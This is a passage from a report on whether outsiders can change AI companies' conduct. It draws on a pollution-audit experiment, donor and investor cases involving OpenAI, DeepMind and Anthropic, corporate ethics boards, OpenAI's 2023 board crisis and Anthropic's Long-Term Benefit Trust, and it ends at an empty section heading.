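For two years, Duflo and colleagues and the state regulator changed the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, a fall of 23 percentage points from 29 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly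 under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

This study can't prove by itself that a company shouldn't pay its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy together, and they say the experiment can't separate their effects. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped independently. Surprise checks might achieve a good deal even if the plant still paid its auditor, and paying auditors from a central fund might achieve much less if nobody checked their work.

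This finding probably applies to AI better than the other two, because it depends more on the auditor's incentives than on the industry, and AI evaluators also need the goodwill of the companies they assess. The remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could take the same standard measurements, and a second team could return within weeks and expect similar readings. There are few AI evaluators, and two competent teams may test the same model in different ways and disagree for honest reasons, so it would be difficult to pay them for accuracy.

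The economists who ran the study also appear to have changed the regulator's permanent rules, although they had no authority over it. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, reports that on 23 January 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random and having their work double-checked, based on the findings. That decision had no control group, and 3ie has an interest in showing that its studies matter, but the new rules closely match what the researchers had tested. The regulator had also been their partner from the start and already believed that its audits were unreliable. In terms of the theory, it had no settled view of the remedy, and the researchers gave it evidence it could check.

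### Applying the results to AI companies

All of these researchers could measure whether companies did what people wanted. A public register showed which companies had committed to a target, monitors recorded each breach in China, and engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Some requests to AI companies are just as easy to check, such as waiting 21 days before using a new model or publishing an evaluator's full report. Others are harder to check. For example, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wanted models to remain easy to monitor, and a company could claim to respect that while its engineers and outside critics disagreed about whether it had.

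The experimenters also asked for smaller changes. None of them asked a company to give up a product or slow down its main business, which is what the most ambitious outsiders want from AI companies. Buntaine and colleagues saw on inspections that almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. The complaints got them to run it but had no meaningful effect on the volume of gas and water the plants discharged, so the plants became cleaner, apparently without producing less. Heeb and Kölbel warn that their result may not extend to expensive reforms. The results are reasonable evidence that outsiders can get an AI company to use a monitoring tool it already has, particularly if a law or a big customer requires it, but almost no evidence about whether they can get it to abandon a promising architecture.

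There are too few AI companies to repeat these experiments on them. A researcher would need more than 800 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one the letters had after a year. Suppose she has only six and writes to three of them, chosen at random. If all three do as she asks and none of the others does, the probability of getting this result by chance is 1 in 20, which scientists usually treat as the borderline for statistical significance. If one of the three refuses and the others still don't comply, the probability rises to 1 in 5.

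The six companies would also watch one another, as OpenAI did when it followed Anthropic on access for evaluators. If a letter had persuaded Anthropic while OpenAI was in the control group, both companies would have acted alike, and the researcher would have concluded that the letter had no effect when it had influenced both. Buntaine and colleagues could look for such side effects by comparing hundreds of cities, but the AI industry has only one group of leading companies.

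A researcher could instead randomise which recommendations she sends, much as Buntaine and colleagues randomised which posts to promote. Suppose an evaluator has 40 small recommendations for one company. She sends 20 of them, chosen at random, and holds the others back for six months. If the company makes 12 of the 20 changes she recommended and 7 of the 20 she held back, her best estimate is that her recommendations caused 5 of the changes, though with so few the estimate would be rough. It would be wrong to hold back a warning about a serious danger, so she could measure only her influence over minor matters this way.

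## Case evidence: donors and investors

Most of the evidence about outsiders' influence on AI companies comes from single cases, because nobody can run a proper experiment on half a dozen companies. A case has no control group, but it can show what outsiders wanted, what they gave for it and what they thought they received. Donors and investors are useful cases because some of them stated their aims before they paid.

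### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, the San Francisco philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy published its case for a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant would provide $10 million a year for three years for general support. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

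Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work its money paid for. It wanted to be close to an organisation at the front of AI research, and thought only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind clearly qualified. It hoped its involvement would lead to more safety research inside OpenAI and make such research more respectable elsewhere. It also expected to learn how the field worked, and to be better placed to react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

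Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. These aims were reasonable but very broad. None of them included a specific decision for OpenAI to make or a deadline for making it, so nobody could easily tell later whether he had succeeded.

The two organisations also had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties probably gave Karnofsky better information than most new directors have. But Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI was a leading company largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, two of whom worked there.

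Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how far the two agreed about the risks. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years. The deeper review would consider whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing the risks of AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one.

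Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not seem to have published its answers. Someone later asked on the online forum LessWrong how it had used its influence on the board. That post, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, received no answers there, though a copy on another forum drew some comments.

### The dispute over the price

At the time, some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, because its $30 million was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if OpenAI gave up a board seat for an amount that hardly mattered to it, it must have been getting something else in return, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other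 AI safety grants combined.

Hoffman worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about those who would come to it a year later. These newcomers would see that Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and the other AI safety organisations, which had not spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems. They would conclude that the whole field approved of OpenAI.

Readers offered other explanations. One suggested that OpenAI valued Karnofsky's advice, and charged for the seat so that it could more easily refuse everyone else. Another pointed out that a billion dollars in pledges is different from money in the bank, so 30 million might have mattered a good deal. Hoffman replied that this would make the grant worse, because the money would have helped to expand an organisation he believed was increasing the danger from AI.

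Evidence from a trial in 2026 suggests that the money did matter. Elon Musk, OpenAI's biggest backer in its early years, testified that he had given it roughly 38 million dollars. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, this was far less than the billion he had first promised. PBS dates these contributions from December 2015 to May 2017, which makes about 25 million dollars a year. Open Philanthropy's 10 million a year was therefore about two-fifths of what Musk had been giving. OpenAI may still have wanted the endorsement, but the low price is no longer good evidence that it did. Hoffman's worry that the grant sped OpenAI up looks better founded than it did in 2017.

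Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has given the fullest reply to that worry. He co-founded Facebook and is, with his wife, Open Philanthropy's main funder, so he has an obvious interest in the answer. He wrote in an online discussion that he had reread some of the messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about them. He put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have raised its next round of money before 2019 and created its for-profit company sooner, though its first funders might have given more instead. He remembered Altman's invitation to join in as relaxed, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined, and he hoped that the grant had actually slowed AI progress.

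Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy's grant, since it was already more than a year old. He is less convincing when he argues that it should have been able to draw on the original funders, including Musk, who had promised up to a billion dollars. Musk had paid only a small part of what he promised, and according to OpenAI, its talks with him about a for-profit company collapsed in September 2017. Without the grant, OpenAI would more likely have had to go to commercial investors early. That might have made it grow faster, or it might have got bad terms because it had little to show them. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the grant sped OpenAI up or slowed it down.

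The only achievement Moskovitz named from Karnofsky's time as a director was encouraging the other leaders to spend time and energy on safety and governance. Moskovitz said he wasn't sure what he could legally share, and that it is generally hard to establish what a board member has changed.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that, all else equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had done some good things and set important precedents, and that another company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He said much of the grant's purpose was "getting to be part of their early decision making", and he believed this had brought benefits, though he did not give an example.

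### The four tests applied to the grant

Showing that OpenAI's conduct changed would require knowing what it did differently after Karnofsky joined the board. In 2019, while the grant was running, OpenAI used a review process for releasing GPT-2, the kind of practice he had meant to encourage. But neither he nor Moskovitz has credited him with it, and there is no public evidence that he asked for it.

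The order of events also counts against giving the grant too much credit. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, so it was already interested in the subject. It had also already changed its mind on one important question. At its launch it had stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view. This change happened before Karnofsky joined the board, although comparing only OpenAI's positions in 2015 and 2020 could easily lead someone to attribute it to him. Open Philanthropy's friends at OpenAI may have contributed to the change, but they could have done so without Open Philanthropy having a board seat.

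It's even harder to say what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Amodei and Christiano already worked there and would presumably have argued for alignment research whether or not Karnofsky did. DeepMind, the natural comparison, can't serve as an untreated control because the investor Jaan Tallinn had sat on its board and was also trying to make it safer.

The arrangement did not last. In 2019, the grant's third year, Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, a hundred times as much as one of Open Philanthropy's instalments. Karnofsky later left the board, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have kept a seat. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. He has since gone to work there too, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* discusses.

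The grant therefore bought access and one vote on the board. But directors depend on executives for information, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, told an interviewer that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). Karnofsky may have steered OpenAI in discussions that nobody has described publicly, but the published evidence doesn't show whether he did.

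A donor who bought a board seat today could leave better evidence. Before each meeting, her representative could write down what the executives were planning and what he intended to ask for, and deposit the note with a lawyer. After five years, when confidentiality mattered less, someone could compare the notes with what the company had done. The comparison would show which requests came before the executives' plans and how many the company granted, though it would not prove what caused each decision.

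### Musk and Tallinn

DeepMind, founded in 2010, was the first AI company whose stated mission was to build AGI. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that DeepMind's founders met their first investor, Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel was then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, which studied the dangers of AI. Musk and Tallinn also invested in DeepMind early on.

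Musk said in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. A small shareholding is enough for that, but it gives little control. Google bought DeepMind the same year. In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, which Fortune (2020) describes as originally a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind. He would have had less reason to fund a rival if his shares had let him influence DeepMind.

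At OpenAI, Musk asked for much more. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary and considered giving him a majority interest and the right to appoint four of its 12 directors, while Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would have appointed one each. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports his testimony that his majority was meant to shrink quickly. OpenAI, which was his opponent in court when it gave its account, says the talks failed because it wouldn't give him absolute control, and that his representative then asked for two more seats for him on the nonprofit's board. Both sides agree that the other founders seriously considered giving him a great deal of power when they needed his money. Musk said he lost confidence that Altman was willing to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and in 2026 a judge dismissed his claims against the company,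 according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

Tallinn, who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, had a more modest theory of what an investor could do. He told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). If a company needs a certain amount of money, an investor who worries about safety can take the place of one who would press for quick profits. He had put more than 100 million dollars into more than 100 startups on this theory. His stake in DeepMind was only about 1 per cent, though he also served on its board.

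In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised 124 million dollars. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found the company. People who spoke to Semafor said they left partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. Tallinn liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but he called it "proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

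By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". An institute he co-founded published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other companies he had funded signed it. Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, and noted that it had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns. But its founders had cared about safety before he became an investor. He could look influential because he had chosen a company that already shared his concerns, just as an asset manager can look influential by asking companies for what they already plan to do.

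Displacing other investors' money also works only if the company stops looking for more. According to Fortune (2023), Google had invested 300 million dollars in Anthropic by early 2023, more than twice the total of the first round. When a company will accept every investment on reasonable terms, a careful investor's money adds to everyone else's rather than replacing it.

Tallinn described his position again in April 2026 on the podcast Manifold. He said he had refused a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work for campaigning organisations. He added that each stakeholder had less of a say as the board grew, and that he found it hard to follow events from Estonia. Asked whether he had helped to persuade Anthropic to hold back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, he answered "not directly". He also said he didn't think he could make a company do something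 it didn't want to do. An investor who has spent years trying to influence AI companies would be tempted to claim some credit, so this is fairly strong evidence that he had little control.

His account also suggests that safety-minded donors and investors may have made matters worse. He said Demis Hassabis had once planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. That became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic and others were close behind. Musk had helped fund OpenAI, and Tallinn had helped fund Anthropic, each hoping for a more responsible developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, extra teams make disaster more likely unless they care much less about who wins. People still disagree about whether the newcomers were careful enough to make up for the extra competition.

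### Donations and the companies' other money

OpenAI would have noticed the loss of 10 million dollars a year in 2017, but it wouldn't now. After investing in 2019, Microsoft put in another 2 billion dollars in 2021 and 10 billion in 2023, and by 2026 OpenAI was worth 852 billion. Open Philanthropy's grant of 30 million dollars is about one 28,000th of that. OpenAI's revenue has also passed 20 billion dollars a year, a rate at which 30 million comes in about every 13 hours.

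Pooling donations wouldn't help much either. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* estimates that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given about 336 million dollars to AI safety, and Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* puts his giving in 2024 at about 51 million. Both figures are rough, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Moskovitz and Tuna's total is about a fortieth of what Microsoft alone put into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Tallinn estimated on Manifold that the world spends less than a billion dollars a year on AI safety and about a trillion on AI and its infrastructure, or more than his 2024 giving every half hour.

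This fits resource dependence theory's prediction that donors lose influence as a company finds other money, but it is weak evidence, because the public record leaves unclear how much influence Open Philanthropy had to lose. Musk's case is better evidence. The founders were willing to discuss giving him a majority in 2017, when he was their biggest source of funds, and a donor of 38 million dollars could not start such a discussion today.

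Earmarked gifts to smaller companies may still work. Fortune reported that in 2020 Tallinn gave 350 ether, a cryptocurrency, to Faculty AI, a London company in which he had already invested, for a programme on problems such as algorithmic bias and data privacy. A company of that size might not have funded the programme on its own. A frontier company can easily afford such a programme, so a gift is unlikely to persuade one that doesn't want it.

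People who study and criticise the companies would still find it hard to replace donors' money. A team of 20 researchers costs several million dollars a year, which is a trivial sum for OpenAI but very difficult for most nonprofits to raise.

### When company wealth funds the outsiders

Donors are becoming less independent of the companies. Moskovitz took part in the Anthropic funding round that Tallinn led, so two of the largest funders of AI safety have invested in a company that their grantees may need to criticise. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and many of its employees hold valuable shares and care about AI safety. Shares in AI companies may now become a main source of support for safety organisations, whereas in 2017 a safety donor was helping to support an AI company.

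A donor can affect what researchers say without threatening anyone. Like the auditors in Gujarat, a safety group might soften a report if it expected to apply for another grant. Donors' choices about whom to fund could have the same effect even if every researcher were honest. Suppose Anthropic's employees prefer to fund technical research that AI companies can use, and few support campaigns to stop the companies from building larger models. Groups that do the technical research will grow faster, and after some years they will provide most of the experts whom journalists and governments consult.

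The pledges are also a problem because they give any safety organisation that hopes for some of the money a financial interest in Anthropic's success, even if it owns no shares. Investors valued Anthropic at 380 billion dollars in February 2026. If a critical report lowered that valuation by 1 per cent, a shareholder with 1 per cent of the company would lose 38 million dollars. If he had promised 80 per cent of his wealth to charity, about 30 million of the loss would fall on the causes he would have supported. Even an evaluator like METR could have this interest without taking a fee from any company it examines.

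The problem may be less severe than this. Anthropic's staff disagree with one another, and some may fund campaigns against the company's policies. Governments and foundations with no stake in AI also fund safety work. Safety organisations already relied heavily on a few rich people, so having more donors might make them more independent, provided the donors didn't all hold shares in the same company.

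Comparing the groups' income over several years would give some evidence. If groups that recommend binding limits on Anthropic received much less from its staff than equally competent groups that don't, that would be a reason to worry, though differences in the quality of their work might explain part of the gap. Donors can reduce the danger by selling their shares before they choose whom to support, or by giving a group several years' funding at once. Paying in instalments would give donors more power over the group, as it would over a company, which is a reason to avoid it when the group's job is to criticise the source of the donor's wealth.

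## Case evidence: ethics councils and governing boards

Some AI companies have given outsiders a formal role without requiring them to invest. Several have set up ethics boards, most of which can only give advice. OpenAI and Anthropic went further and gave people who owned no shares legal power over who runs the company.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what money and information it gets. One bad choice can make a board useless. For example, members can't veto a project they never hear about, and the company may ignore even well-informed members if they have no veto.

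### Google's council of 2019

Google offered outsiders very little power through its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019. The council could not stop a project, and Google had not promised to take its advice. Google planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. The council's eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

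Acquisti resigned within days in protest at how Google had set up the council. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Some also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The council had never met, so it did not change Google's research.

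Schuett and colleagues conclude that a company should leave the first appointments to people with enough time and expertise, such as a special committee. Better appointments might have prevented the petition. But the members would still have had only four meetings a year to follow one of the world's largest AI research programmes, and no power to make the company do anything.

### Axon's ethics board

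Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, isn't a frontier AI company, but its ethics board lasted long enough to give real advice. Axon set it up in 2018. The board had 11 members and held two official meetings a year, and a member who attended both earned $15,000 plus travel expenses. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research for the board and drafted its reports, so the board had more help than Google had planned for its council.

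In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put facial recognition on its body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. This is good evidence of influence. Axon acted after the board's advice and a year before Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police forces, so it wasn't simply following them. The change also lasted for some years. In December 2025, long after the board had ceased to exist, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun to test Axon cameras that could recognise faces.

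Axon's ethics board broke up over a plan for armed drones. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. A majority of the board had recently advised against a smaller trial of armed drones with police, and Axon had not consulted the board about using them in schools. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but many other people were also criticising the plan that week.

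The board had no right to hear about a product before Axon announced it, and no power to delay one. A rule requiring even 30 days' notice would have let members object privately before Axon committed itself. They gave up any further say by resigning. Axon later created a new council, which, according to Schuett and colleagues, gives feedback on a limited number of products.

### DeepMind and Google

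When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reporters learned that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. For years, neither company would name the board's members. According to later press accounts, the board met in 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, with Musk present, and Google did not continue with it.

DeepMind's founders may have secured much more formal power than an advisory council would have. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that they had a signed agreement giving an ethics board ultimate control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the agreement had two serious weaknesses. Nobody could hold Google to it in public, because the text was secret. It also would have given the board no power over DeepMind's ordinary research until somebody decided that the research had produced AGI, which has no agreed definition.

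The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Resource dependence theory explains this outcome fairly well. Before the sale, Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, so the founders could ask for conditions. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and computing power. DeepMind lost 477 million pounds in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off 1.1 billion pounds that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind the company they wanted to protect. Although they ran DeepMind day to day, they were outsiders on this question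 because the decision was Google's.

DeepMind also has an internal review committee, which the company says helped shape the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Schuett and colleagues note that insiders find it easier to get information and understand how the company works. But management can disband an internal committee whenever it likes, and the committee's members have less protection than outsiders if they argue for something unpopular.

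### Decisions that bind the company

When Schuett, Reuel and Carlier were writing, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board that could make binding decisions. It can overrule Meta on which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta put several years' funding into a trust in advance, so it can't easily punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by cutting its budget. The board had 22 part-time members and a budget of 20 million dollars a year.

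Meta gave its Oversight Board control over individual posts, which was a small concession, and the board has no say in what AI the company builds. Schuett and colleagues expect most companies to refuse to give an ethics board such power over more important matters. They also point out that a contract can't force a company to obey. The worst legal consequence of breaking it is having to pay, and a frontier AI company could afford a large penalty to launch a valuable model on time.

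A board of directors has a stronger position because it is part of the company and can replace the people who run it. At OpenAI, a nonprofit's board controlled the business, could dismiss the chief executive, and had a legal duty to put the nonprofit's charitable purpose before profit. In its operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

### November 2023 at OpenAI

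In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

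On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and talks began.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati, who had sided with Altman. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

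On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and eventually more than 700 of roughly 770 employees did. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

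Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

In exchange for the old directors giving way, Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. He then rejoined the board, and three new directors were added.

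### Why the right to dismiss him was not enough

The directors reversed their decision without a court order, because the company could not work without its staff and nine in ten employees had threatened to leave. The threat was believable because Microsoft had the computers the staff would need and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same research there. If the directors had refused, they might have controlled a company of about 70 people while the other 700 worked at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who thought Altman dangerous had a reason to prefer his return to that outcome.

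Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024) that OpenAI's employees united behind Altman's return because they all had a financial interest in the for-profit business. The crisis put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars. OpenAI had moved its staff from the nonprofit to the business, which left few people to defend the nonprofit's side. According to Chan Loui, the nonprofit had reported only about 19 million dollars in assets for 2022.

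The letter doesn't show how many employees signed because of money. Some trusted Altman, and others were angry that the board wouldn't explain itself. Because colleagues could see who had signed, even employees who privately agreed with the board had a reason to sign.

The board's silence was probably its worst mistake. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check, and cheap talk theory predicts they would discount the accusation. Toner explained much later that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. If they had published examples on the Friday, some staff might have waited before signing, and Microsoft might have been slower to offer everyone a job, though it's impossible to say whether this would have been enough.

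Of the design choices that Schuett and colleagues list, OpenAI's board had responsibility for the whole company and the power to make binding decisions, but it lacked resources. The outside directors were part-time volunteers who relied on executives for information. They had no staff of their own to prepare the case against Altman, find a successor or talk to investors beforehand. Although the directors had formal authority, the employees and Microsoft determined in practice whether their decision to remove him would last.

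The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can make AI research safer. Shear said that the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and the WilmerHale review also attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. The directors had not asked for a slower training run or a new safeguard. A board might more easily win a dispute over a smaller matter, because employees would be much less likely to leave over a delayed launch than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive. But the next directors might be reluctant to start such a dispute after seeing what happened to their predecessors.

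### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Two months before the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic announced a different arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic value but carry the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of these directors would rise over time and as the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment that it was not yet ready to hold up as an example to others.

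Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. Existing trustees choose new ones, though Anthropic says they consult the company. By October 2026 only one of the original five remained, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who heads a think tank on national security; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

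The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But if trustees can expect senior posts at the company afterwards, they have a reason not to annoy it, even if they own no shares.

Trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they count as outsiders in this report, though they have an unusually strong power to choose the people who decide. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace any who refused. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions, but the known way to do this is also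 through its directors. Anthropic has to tell the trustees in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to act.

The board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held them on 7 October 2026. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held the two seats elected by ordinary shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi represented investors. The Trust could fill the other four. It had appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and loops infers that it had also appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

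That vacancy matters because the Trust's directors could outvote the others four to three if all seven seats were filled. With six directors, a vote on whether to launch a model could end three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie. He could not do so if he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal. In most other votes, the Trust lacked a majority because it had not used its right to one for five months.

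The Trust's directors also don't have to vote together or as the trustees would like. Like other directors, they must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They depend on managers for most of what they know. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and neither is an AI researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. This could weaken the Trust because, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests, directors who can't judge a risk themselves will usually accept what management proposes.

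### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic said at the outset that most changes to the Trust would need the trustees' agreement. It also included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without that agreement. The majority required would rise as the Trust gained power. In October 2026, loops could not find this procedure in the company's certificate of incorporation, and concluded that it must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time.

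Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November 2026 and created new kinds of share to keep control. One special share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Class A shares, which the public can buy and the founders also hold, carry the other 49.9 per cent. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), selling more shares can't dilute the founders' majority while the special share exists. Employees other than the founders get their own share class, with votes on a few specified matters.

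Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic has made the outcome at OpenAI easier to repeat, because its founders and staff could win by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave, which would have hurt them if Microsoft had broken its promise. Anthropic's founders and staff also have much more money at stake than the trustees. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei at the end of September, including some stock options. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, and at that price that many shares would be worth about $22 billion.

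The new structure protects the Trust from pressure by outside investors, who can't outvote it or elect their own directors, but they can still sell their shares. If the Trust's directors held back a profitable model and the share price fell, every employee who owned shares would lose money and might begin to blame the Trust. However, the founders' special share won't last forever, and once most of the founders have left, the Trust will have much more control.

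### What the Trust has visibly done

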